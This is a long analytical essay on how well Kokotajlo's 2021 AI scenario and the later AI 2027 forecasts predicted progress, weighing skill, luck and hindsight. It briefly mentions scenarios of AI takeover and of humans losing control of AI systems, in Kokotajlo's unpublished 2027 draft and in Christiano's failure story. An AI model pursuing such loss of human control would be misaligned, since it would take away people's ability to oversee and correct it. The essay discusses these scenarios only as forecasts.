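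Open Philanthropy's 2023 review of Metaculus forecasts mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that Metaculus users had expected too much progress. So a forecaster who checked the record when Kokotajlo was writing his scenario would have found no clear reason to predict faster progress on every AI question. The large underestimates of progress came later, mostly on language models.

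AI Impacts repeated its survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT. The researchers it surveyed did worse this time. They expected that it would be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, or answer easily researched factual questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached both milestones within months, according to Cotra.

Benchmark forecasts improved sooner. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023. He slightly overestimated the MATH result, which fell at his 41st percentile, and slightly underestimated the MMLU result, which fell at his 66th. Metaculus users did about as well. Hypermind's crowd did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside its distribution, even though its forecasters had an extra month of information.

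Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and his own forecasts first, followed by the tournament's experts, its superforecasters and then Hypermind. The ranking rests on only two benchmarks, and because the tournament hadn't asked about 2023, he judged its 2024 forecasts against Metaculus's updated forecasts for that year.

More usefully, he checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had predicted that larger models, more training on mathematics and improved written reasoning could each add a few points on MATH. Larger models and improved written reasoning probably did. But he had forgotten that larger models would also learn from more data, and the new record-holder had trained on a much smaller amount of specialized mathematical text than Minerva. His forecast was close partly because these mistakes offset each other.

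By 2025 forecasters had become fairly good at predicting benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. Forecasters still underestimated progress by about 13 points on OSWorld, a test of computer use, and by 20 points on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

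### The other stories of 2021

The obvious stories to compare with *What 2026 looks like* are the others from the same project. Kokotajlo and Katja Grace held the vignettes workshop online on 25 and 26 June 2021, after a smaller trial a few months earlier. AI Impacts describes the project's work up to that October as two small workshops. It published only some of the resulting stories, so the collection doesn't show how many people attempted one.

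AI Impacts' collection *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021) isn't a good source of forecasts either. It combines stories from the project, most of them drafts, with mainstream science fiction. Readers can sort the list by theme or type of scenario, though many entries are incomplete. The editors chose works that seemed plausible or evocative enough to be worth thinking about, and didn't require them to include dates.

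One reader posted a short vignette under Kokotajlo's announcement of the workshop. In it, AI becomes good at generating persuasive ideologies, political fanatics take over research institutions, and neighbours fight small civil wars. Society then forgets how to build the AI that caused the trouble and struggles to make good chips. After many years of stagnation, people slowly become immune to the ideologies. The vignette resembles the propaganda chapters of Kokotajlo's scenario, but it can't be scored because none of its events has a date.

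Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, from April 2021, also has no dated claims that a grader could use. In the story, people let AI systems run more and more of the economy until they no longer understand what the systems are doing, and eventually lose control. Christiano said he had made the alignment problem harder than he expected it to be, and society's response more competent. He was exploring one way things could go wrong rather than giving his best guess.

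*AI 2041*, by the investor Kai-Fu Lee and the novelist Chen Qiufan, came out in September 2021, a month after Kokotajlo's scenario. It contains ten short stories, each followed by an essay by Lee. The stories are set around 2041, so their main claims can't be scored until then.

Sam Altman's March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* is the only one of these works with dated claims that are already due. Altman, who runs OpenAI, mainly argued for a tax on companies and land that would pay every American adult a share of the wealth AI creates. He also predicted that programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years. Both predictions were right, since people were using chatbots for both tasks well before March 2026. They weren't very difficult to get right, though, because software for reviewing contracts already existed in 2021 and he didn't say how good the medical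 advice would be.

Altman also expected AI to do assembly-line work within ten years and perhaps become a companion. Companion chatbots already existed when he wrote. The assembly-line claim is open until 2031, and it will be hard to judge because factories have used robots for decades.

Altman has two clear hits and the others have none yet, compared with the 35 claims that Spicer graded in the first three chapters of Kokotajlo's scenario. Very few published stories could therefore have competed with it on accuracy. Nobody knows how many unpublished ones there were, which matters for judging how much of Kokotajlo's success was luck.

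### Trends, crowds and stories

Training cost is the best quantity for comparing the crowd, the model and the story, because all three included a forecast of it. The tournament's median forecast of about $35 million for 2024 was much further off than Cotra's spending path or Kokotajlo's story, even though the crowd had one or two more years of information. Cotra and Kokotajlo both assumed that spending would keep growing quickly, while the crowd gave more weight to reasons why growth might stop.

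Trend extrapolations and crowd forecasts of the next text-prediction record came within a few percent, but the 2021 crowd expected much slower progress than occurred in what models could do with that ability. Kokotajlo's scenario has no benchmark scores, so we can't say whether he would have forecast MATH scores more accurately. He did expect useful chatbots and a lot of commercial interest, which fits what happened far better than the surveyed researchers' view that AI was years away from writing a school essay.

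But Kokotajlo may have missed what the contest's forecasters missed, which is how well models could solve mathematics problems by writing out their working step by step. Minerva got half of the MATH benchmark right this way by June 2022, while in Kokotajlo's story engineers are still disappointed with the method in 2024.

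## Was the scenario's accuracy skill, luck or hindsight?

Kokotajlo showed skill in 2021, mainly in knowing what to pay attention to, but the count of 19 correct claims overstates it. Many of the 19 follow from one or two good bets, and some are vague enough that a generous reader would mark them correct. Getting the exact years right took some luck, as he says himself. Hindsight has probably affected the praise for the scenario more than its record, because the text has been public since August 2021 and only the way people read it has changed.

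### How many stories were there to choose from?

People still discuss this story because much of it came true. If enough people write about the future, one of them will look prophetic even if none of them knows anything. Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, wrote in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that pundits make so many predictions that "a few are bound to be bull's eyes".

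Suppose 50 people each wrote a story, and each story had a 2% chance of looking this good by luck. The chance that none of them does is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. The answer depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Comparable stories | At least one looks this good, if each has a 2% chance | If each has a 0.2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
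| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 200 | 98% | 33% |

The real number is probably nearer the top of the table, because few published stories from 2021 made dated claims. Unpublished stories matter less, because a perfect forecast that first appeared in 2026 wouldn't impress anyone. But the pool is larger if we include essays, talks and social media posts, any of which could have become famous for being right.

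The 64% is the chance that at least one writer gets lucky, which is different from the chance that Kokotajlo did. Suppose that 5 of the 50 writers are skilled and have a 20% chance of producing a story this good, while the other 45 have a 2% chance. On average, the skilled writers produce one such story and the others produce 0.9. The writer of such a story is therefore about 53% likely to be skilled, compared with 10% for a writer picked at random. The figure would be the same with 500 writers in the same proportions. Selection is a good reason to doubt at first that any particular forecaster is skilled, but a good record is still evidence of skill.

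Some people also noticed the story before anyone could know how accurate it would be. The Alignment Newsletter linked to *What 2026 looks like* a week after Kokotajlo published it, and a forecasting newsletter did so within the month. The other 49 would be irrelevant to a reader who decided then to track this story. But newsletters link to many things, so a link doesn't show that anyone expected the story to be accurate.

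Selection can also distort judgments about a whole school of thought. Kokotajlo told Collier that "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked" on AI. He named Shane Legg as someone who had been right. Legg, when he founded DeepMind, expected general AI in the late 2020s, so his forecast can't be counted as a hit yet. Kokotajlo also said that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and a few others at AI companies had expected general AI by now. He considers them a small minority compared with the people who dismissed the idea for years, and he may be right. But measuring how well bold AI forecasters do requires counting those misses along with Kokotajlo's hits.

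### Readers who know the ending

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Spicer marked 19 of the 35 claims (54%) fully right. Giving half a point for each of the 9 partly right claims raises the score to 67%.

How much credit a near miss deserves is a matter of taste, and people tend to be more generous to their own side. Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from political and economic experts. According to Jason Collins's review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, experts who had been wrong often said their prediction had nearly come true. Almost none gave the same credit to people whose different predictions had also failed.

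The scenario's graders also knew what had happened, and this may have affected them more than generosity did. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments on this effect. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave a probability for each of four outcomes. For some groups, the account ended with a sentence giving the supposed outcome, which was false in three of the four versions.

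Fischhoff made 24 comparisons, and in every one the students who had read that an outcome occurred thought it more likely than the students who hadn't. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. Students who had read that the British won gave that outcome a 57% probability, compared with 34% among those who hadn't. On average, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it.

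Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. The difference was still 9.2 points, about 15% smaller than before, and the reduction wasn't statistically significant. In a third experiment, students guessed what uninformed students at other universities had answered, and the difference was 8.7 points.

Kokotajlo suggested to Collier that readers ask how crazy the 2021 story would have seemed to them at the time. The question is sensible, but if Fischhoff is right, most people can't answer it accurately, because they will overestimate how obvious the story would have seemed to themselves and to everyone else.

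Hindsight works against Kokotajlo as well as for him. A fair-minded expert in 2021 might have given one of his claims a 40% chance. If knowing that the claim came true doubles the odds a reader assigns to it, a reader in 2026 will think it had a 57% chance and will give him less credit for getting it right.

But knowing the outcome also changes which details seem important. Fischhoff's passage mentions that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read that the British won thought this was highly relevant, much more so than students who had read that the Gurkas won. Similarly, a reader who knows about AI agents will pay attention to the "bureaucracies" in Kokotajlo's story and may skim past the million people playing Diplomacy online.

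Judgments of a forecast can soften over time because it becomes hard to see that the forecast was a few months early. In a comment thread from around the turn of 2023, a reader told Kokotajlo that his 2022 chapter looked slightly too optimistic because GPT-3 wasn't really obsolete yet. Kokotajlo thought it was, but admitted he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than those the public could use. Two years later, Spicer gave the 2022 chapter the highest score of the three he graded.

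The research on hindsight is famous, but attempts to repeat it have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study, lists one success and two failures. The success, with 890 participants, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, the opposite of the usual finding. But they still remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been. Fischhoff had found the same memory error among people who predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. So we should be especially careful with anyone who says in 2026 that they found the story plausible all along.

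None of these experiments measures how much hindsight changes a grader's score. Fischhoff's students spent half an hour on events they had never heard of, whereas Spicer compared a fixed text with events he had lived through. The wording of a prediction limits how much a grader can reinterpret it. A grader can't read "5x10^25 FLOPs" as a different number, but "the hype is building" would fit almost any year in which AI did well.

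### What would stricter grading look like?

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took more precautions than Spicer, who worked mostly alone for about an hour and kept the vague claims in. They collected 81 forecasts for the year 2020 from publications of the 1990s, including an adventure novel, and threw out statements too vague to assess, such as "growing role of information". Ten senior scientists graded the rest independently, with at least four grades for each forecast and partial credit for partly true ones. Kott and Perconti concluded that the forecasts were quite accurate, and much more so for information technology than for technology with physical effects.

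A fixed rule for dates would also help. Kott and Perconti describe a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues that counted a forecast as successful only if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's time horizon. An event predicted for ten years ahead could be up to three years early or late. By this rule, about 38% of technology forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those for longer periods.

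Kokotajlo would lose some partial credit under the rule. His story, published in August 2021, put American chip controls in mid-2024, by Astral Codex Ten's reading. That was almost three years ahead, so the rule allows an error of about ten months, but the controls came more than a year and a half earlier than predicted. He placed AI playing Diplomacy about four years ahead, so the rule allows an error of a little over a year, but it happened about three years early. Both predictions would be misses. His prediction that useful assistants would arrive in 2026 would be a hit.

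Kokotajlo's strict score of 54% is still higher than the 38% in Fye's study, which is some evidence that he did better than a typical technology forecaster. The two scores are hard to compare, because each forecast in Fye's study gave a year for a particular technological event, while many of Kokotajlo's claims describe a mood or a trend. A grader who gave nothing for near misses and rejected five of the 19 claims Spicer marked fully right, as too vague or too easy, would give Kokotajlo 40%.

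### A few bets, counted many times

The 35 claims are not 35 separate tests of Kokotajlo's judgment, because many of them follow almost automatically from his main bet, that language models would keep improving as they got bigger and that people would pay to use them. Anyone who expected that should also have expected larger training bills, new startups, venture capital, excited newspaper articles and a fight over chips.

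Suppose, for example, that there is a 50% chance that scaling keeps working. If it does, each of the 35 claims has a 70% chance of being right, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. Overall, each claim has a 45% chance. If the claims were independent, a forecaster would have about a 17% chance of getting at least 19 right. Because they all depend on scaling, the chance is about 49%. In this example, getting 19 right mostly reflects being right about scaling, which had a 50% chance.

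Statisticians have a standard approximation for the number of independent observations that a set of linked ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of claims and ρ is the average correlation between them. With 35 claims and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is about 8. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 3. Nobody has measured the correlation for Kokotajlo's claims, but anything in this range would make a percentage based on 35 claims look far more precise than it is.

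But the story predicted more than continued scaling. Kokotajlo expected companies to turn from making models bigger to fine-tuning them and running them for longer, whereas someone who believed only in scaling would have predicted ever bigger models. He also expected this activity to have no visible effect on world economic growth by 2026, which many people excited about scaling might not have predicted.

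One reasonable way to divide the whole story, including the last two chapters, gives six bets. Three have done well:

- Language models keep improving and find paying customers.
- The effort shifts from making models bigger to getting more out of them.
- World growth doesn't visibly accelerate by 2026.

Three have done badly:

- Chip factories catch up with demand by 2024.
- Training on games turns language models into agents.
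- AI propaganda splits the internet into ideological territories.

Three correct bets out of six is a modest score, and another reader could divide the story into different bets. But the bets aren't equally important. People seriously disagreed about scaling in 2021, and a reader who had acted on the scaling bet alone would have been well prepared for the next five years.

### Does detail make a forecast better or only more convincing?

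A story with more details can't be more probable than the same story with fewer, because each added detail could turn out to be wrong. But people often judge the more detailed story to be more probable. In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55, and 58% chose the second.

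People make this error partly because age is a cause of heart attacks, so the two facts fit together. The error rate fell to 29% when the question was about one man's heart attack and another man's age.

A motive has a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank four possible findings. In one group, 23% ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee above the possibility that he was a drug addict. The share was 50% in another group, whose list said he had killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". The motive made the murder more believable, although it ruled out every murder with a different motive.

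A narrative scenario is full of such links. For example, propaganda tools get cheaper, so campaigns use them, so their opponents build separate platforms, so the internet splits. Each step gives a reason for the next, so the whole sequence seems more likely than its individual steps. The LessWrong essay *Conjunction Fallacy* applies this research to futurists and prompts readers to consider how many details their favourite one adds.

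This research is a reason to discount any approval the story received in 2021, since readers may have been responding to its coherence. It doesn't explain why much of the story then came true, because events don't become more likely when they make a good story. If the details were independent, we should be more impressed when a detailed story comes true.

Tetlock tested something closer to what Kokotajlo did. He asked experts about the possible break-up of Canada, and their probabilities for a few simple outcomes added up to 100%, as they should. After he split those outcomes into detailed scenarios, with different combinations of election results, referendums and economic downturns, the probabilities added up to 158% on average. According to Collins, the worst affected were the "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas and change their minds readily. They had been his best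 forecasters, but their probabilities added up to 209%. Even after these were adjusted to add up to 100%, the foxes were no more accurate than the "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

In *Mind Wide Open*, a post about these results, the economist Bryan Caplan adds that the exercise led experts to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Foxes who specialized in the subject were the most vulnerable. An AI researcher who spends weeks imagining the future of AI in detail may be similarly vulnerable.

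Kokotajlo, by contrast, wrote a single path and attached no probabilities to it, so he had none that could add up to 158%. The risk is greater for a writer who uses a story to decide how likely something is, or for a reader who comes to think four rival internets are a serious possibility because they can now picture them. Kokotajlo described propaganda in more detail than almost anything else, and it was his biggest miss. We would expect this from Tetlock's results, but it is only one case, and Kokotajlo also described the training of chatbots in detail.

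### Would an insider have found it ordinary?

A forecast shows skill only if it is better than what a competent person would have predicted with the same information. In a 2025 comment, Thane Ruthenis called the story "surprisingly prescient". He was impressed that it had predicted the successes of language models and also their failures, including startups whose products didn't quite work and models that had trouble acting independently. But in 2021 he barely knew how deep learning worked, so he asked Kokotajlo whether the best-informed people of the time would have considered the story a slightly boring default.

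Kokotajlo's answer mostly supports the objection. He remembered that the predictions "weren't as wild to insiders as they were to everyone else", and that various people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him the story seemed about right. Ruthenis had also asked whether Kokotajlo's predictions were unusually good, or were fairly basic ones about things that nobody else was looking at. Kokotajlo replied that making basic predictions about things others overlook is the best way to make unusually good ones.

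This is a good answer, because investors who buy a neglected company early deserve credit even if their arithmetic is simple. But it limits what we can infer from his success. By the mid-2020s, language models had the attention of governments, investors and professional forecasters, so he no longer had the advantage of looking where others weren't. Ruthenis made this point himself, comparing the later task to beating a market after other investors have started paying attention.

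The insiders' approval is weaker evidence than it sounds. Recognizing a plausible story is much easier than writing one, for the reasons Tversky and Kahneman found. Kokotajlo was also recalling what people told him almost four years earlier, and friends who thought the story was nonsense may have kept quiet. People who found the story about right presumably thought the propaganda chapter was about right too. Even if insiders did hold these views, very few wrote them down with dates, so we can't check whether their forecasts would have been as accurate.

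How much skill he gets credit for therefore depends on the baseline. He did very well compared with the paid forecasters and surveyed researchers of 2021 and 2022, who badly underestimated language models. He may have been about average compared with the researchers building those models, who, unlike him, did not publish their forecasts.

### Could a simple formula have done as well?

Tetlock's study is best known for finding that experts forecast badly. About 280 experts made some 28,000 predictions, typically by choosing among three outcomes, such as growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Gardner and Tetlock write in Cato Unbound that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a formula that predicted more of the same. Foxes, the experts who drew on many ideas rather than one big one, sometimes beat that formula by a small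 margin, but proper statistical models did better than all the experts.

Collins points out that the experts still did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, and that random guessing is harder to beat than it sounds when somebody has already narrowed the future to three sensible options. Kokotajlo had to come up with the options himself, and someone guessing at random wouldn't have written anything resembling his 2023 chapter.

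Psychologists have found much the same in other fields. Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that simple statistical rules predict people's behaviour at least as well as trained clinicians. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same outcomes, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and the experts did clearly better in 6% to 16%.

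Formulas like these work because they can be fitted to a long record. A hospital can compare a rule with thousands of patients whose outcomes it knows. Transformative AI has never arrived, so no formula for its date can be fitted to past arrivals, and Bio Anchors, though also called a model, lacks the advantages of the models in Tetlock's or Grove's studies. The findings apply much better to quantities with a history, such as the price of compute. Even there, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, noted that extrapolation had worked for technology in general but that nobody had shown it worked for AI.

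A simple formula that predicts no change is still useful for checking the scenario. It would have been right about several of Kokotajlo's claims, including that world growth wouldn't accelerate and that self-driving cars weren't coming soon. He deserves little credit for these unless someone at the time seriously expected otherwise. But the formula would have missed the revenue, the size of the training runs and the hundreds of millions of users.

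The other formula extends the latest trend. Another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which took little more than a year, would have produced a model with over 17 trillion parameters in 2021. Kokotajlo predicted half a trillion for 2023. Google's PaLM had 540 billion in 2022, and although OpenAI didn't disclose the size of GPT-4, nobody seriously thinks it was near 17 trillion. He did better here than either formula because he expected growth in model size to slow.

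### Stopping before 2027

The published story ends just before the AI takeover in Kokotajlo's draft for 2027, and no grader has counted that draft. Kokotajlo told Ruthenis that in the published chapters he was trying to predict "pretty business-as-usual" growth in AI capabilities, and we should expect a forecaster to look good on the ordinary part of a forecast.

Accuracy was already falling, and Spicer's average had dropped to 1.13 out of 2 for 2024. The verdicts Kokotajlo and Collier reached for 2026 average about 0.75, although they didn't use Spicer's method and the year isn't over. A 2027 chapter would probably have lowered the overall score even without a takeover.

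The average would barely reflect even the most important mistake, though. Over all five chapters, the 50 claims with a verdict earn 62 points, or 1.24 each. If the story had also wrongly predicted an AI takeover in 2027, the average would fall only to 1.22, because the end of human control would count as one claim, the same as the growth of the chatbot market.

Kokotajlo later told readers about the draft himself, which is a good answer to any accusation that he stopped to protect his record. But the missing chapter is still just as hard to score, and readers who know only the published story will judge him too favourably, or at least too early.

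*Forecasting AI Progress* lists as an open question whether we can use near-term progress to judge a long-term forecast before its date arrives. Collier similarly asked Kokotajlo how much his record should make her believe his later, more alarming predictions. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either", he said. He thinks we should measure how far ahead a forecast reaches in technological transitions as well as in years. By his count, the 2021 story covers three transitions, the last of them to AI agents. He expects at least four more, including systems that keep learning while in use, completely new designs, and an intelligence explosion.

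If he has an 80% chance of getting each transition right, he would get three in a row 51% of the time and seven in a row 21% of the time. A forecaster with a 50% chance on each would get three in a row 12.5% of the time and seven in a row less than 1% of the time. Three successes therefore can't distinguish these two forecasters very well. The takeover in his draft would be a much harder test, and we will know by the end of 2027 whether it happened on time.

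## Did the next scenario and the next models repeat the pattern?

The pattern partly repeated. Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*, has again been more accurate about technology than about politics and public opinion, but this time progress on most measures was slower than it predicted. The forecasts of the formal models released with it have changed far more than the scenario's track record has, and in November 2026 new evidence fell well outside the latest version's forecast.

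One success can't show that a method works, so these later forecasts are a useful test. The forecasters gave numbers in advance and scored them within months, which leaves little room for hindsight, but most of the scorers were grading their own forecasts.

### Turning a story into a speed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI that takes over its coding and then its research. This leads to superintelligence over the course of 2027. The story has two endings, one where the company slows down and one where it races on. The authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They said their goal was predictive accuracy and planned to give prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

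The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. In Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025. It converted each quantitative prediction into a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as in the story. Its overall figure was about 65%. To turn a pace into a new date, stretch the time since publication:

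new date = April 2025 + (date in the story − April 2025) / pace

The story reaches full coding automation at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication.

| Pace | Full coding automation |
|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 |

These dates are based on the assumption that every later stage slips by the same proportion. The authors expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the start of the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2028.

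The estimated pace also depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred the category figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than direct measures of what AI can do. This choice is reasonable, but it moves the date by most of a year.

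The 65% pace is almost exactly what Kokotajlo expected. His median at publication implied that the takeoff would start one year later than in the story, which would make the pace 21/33, or 64%.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% by August 2026. Kokotajlo used 75% for his own forecast. Some of the rise may have come from the graders dropping the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power.

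### Revenue ahead, public attention behind

| Item | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
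| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Chinese models' lag, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |

Revenue has been the clearest underestimate. Todd (2026) makes the September 2026 comparison in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and identifies the company as Anthropic.

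The AI Futures Project said its biggest predictive error was about public attention to AI. The poll it had chosen to measure this showed no rise, though the authors think AI has become much more prominent and that they may have picked a poor measure. They also conceded that "China Wakes Up", their section for mid-2026, looked like a miss. In the story, OpenBrain's security is good enough by then to stop criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. The authors doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that level, since neither was secure against its own AI agents.

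The authors were happier with their descriptions of AI agents. The story was right that agents in mid-2025 would be able to order a burrito but struggle to win many users, and that coding agents would begin to change programmers' work. Other passages deserve less credit. The authors acknowledged that their account of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when they published. One reader gave the claim that companies "frequently" update their models a B- or a B, and complained that the authors had never defined the word.

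In February, the item furthest behind was the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, at a pace of only 17%. This item mattered most for the story's ending. The blog Second Thoughts argued that it was also the most important part of the forecast, and that benchmark scores and data centres accounted for much of the 65%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% came mainly from a mistake about the starting point. After they published, METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Kokotajlo and Lifland then lowered their estimate of the speed-up from AI in early 2025, and their estimate for the end of the year roughly matched their original one for the beginning. They think the speed-up grew roughly as fast as they had predicted, but from a lower base. This is a fair explanation, but misjudging the starting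 point is still a forecasting error, and it delays every later date.

Outside reviewers have mostly been favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. Five months of predicted progress therefore took six, a pace of about 83%, though the review noted that these predictions were the easiest to verify. Todd called the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, but he relied on the authors' own figure of 70–90%, so his verdict isn't an independent measurement.

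### The models behind the story

The scenario came with research supplements, including a formal forecast of when companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized this forecast in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025).

The forecast used two methods. The first, "benchmarks and gaps", estimated when AI would master a set of machine-learning research problems, then added time for the differences between those problems and real work. The second extrapolated METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete. The horizon for an 80% success rate was 15 minutes at the start, and the central estimate was that it would double in 4.5 months. Each forecaster chose the horizon that would correspond to a superhuman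 coder. Lifland chose ten years and his colleague Nikola chose a month and a half. The model then added a few months for the AI to become cheap, and adjusted for AI speeding up its own development.

The forecasters gave about 40% probability to steady doubling and another 40% to a "superexponential" curve, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. titotal worked out the formula for that curve:

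H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time, α the 10% reduction and t the time elapsed. When t reaches T₀/α, or 45 months, the bracketed term is zero and the horizon is infinite. The starting horizon doesn't affect this date.

With a working year of 2,000 hours, and before any speed-up from AI research, the two curves give these times to reach each threshold:

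| Threshold | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

On the second curve, an 80-fold disagreement about how capable a superhuman coder must be moves the date by only eight months, so the forecast depends mostly on the choice of curve. When a Reddit user lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date was still 2026.

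titotal found the arguments for the curve weak. The forecasters had given no range for the 10%, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. They argued that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one hour to one week, but didn't test this. They also argued that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training. titotal pointed out that this would make progress look faster than it was, and Lifland removed the argument.

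Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland accepted several corrections and paid titotal $500. He agreed that a graph they had publicized didn't show a typical run of the model. But he defended guessing at factors that nobody has data on, because leaving them out is also a guess, and he called the model the "least bad" one available. His revised version had medians of 2029 and 2030 and still put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 at about 25–40%. He said that even someone certain that growth wasn't superexponential should put that chance above 10%.

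Other readers disagreed about what such a model is for. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* criticized titotal for sometimes demanding too close a fit to past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepted most of the criticism but still defended imperfect models as useful in practice. Its author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the model. In the discussion under Lifland's reply, one reader said that forecasters who choose a sensitive function and then pick the inputs that feel right might as well draw the graph by hand. Another thought the model had only ever been a check that the authors' worldview didn't contradict the known trends.

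The February grading partly tested the model. METR's 80% horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reaches superhuman coders in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the faulty graph. The close match with the model run is little evidence for or against the disputed superexponential curve. Over ten months, a 15-minute horizon would grow to 70 minutes with steady doubling and to 78 minutes on the superexponential curve, so either would have fitted.

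### A new model and moving dates

Around the start of 2026, the group replaced this model with the AI Futures Model. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", the point where a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast for it was late 2029.

By April, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons, including new METR data and a shorter estimated doubling time. Kokotajlo had also cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The model takes this informal judgment as a numerical input.

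The August update added a simpler calculation. If AI makes programmers U times as fast, assume that U − 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((U needed − 1) / (U now − 1))

Kokotajlo assumed that the speed-up, U, is 2 now and would be 20 with an automated coder, and that U − 1 doubles every five months. This gives 21 months, or May 2028. But estimates of the current speed-up ranged from 1.04, near the low end of the range in a METR study, to an average of 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. A better formula wouldn't help much while forecasters disagree this much about the current speed-up.

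The group ran its full model in three ways, based on time horizons, coding speed-up and company revenue, and got similar dates from each. They found this somewhat encouraging, but acknowledged that their existing views could have subconsciously biased their choice of inputs. Their overall medians for an automated coder still differed by more than two years: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

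### Forecasts for one year ahead

Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors, has also made short-range predictions by judgment. In December 2024 she answered a public survey about the end of 2025, and later scored her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her predictions were too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered. She underestimated revenue, predicting that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a combined $17 billion a year, when they reached about $30.5 billion.

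Cotra said this was the reverse of the usual view that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate usefulness. Her miss came partly from the survey's outdated starting figure of about $4.5 billion, when the companies' actual figure was probably nearer $6.4 billion. Applying her growth rate to the higher figure gives about $24 billion, which is still too low.

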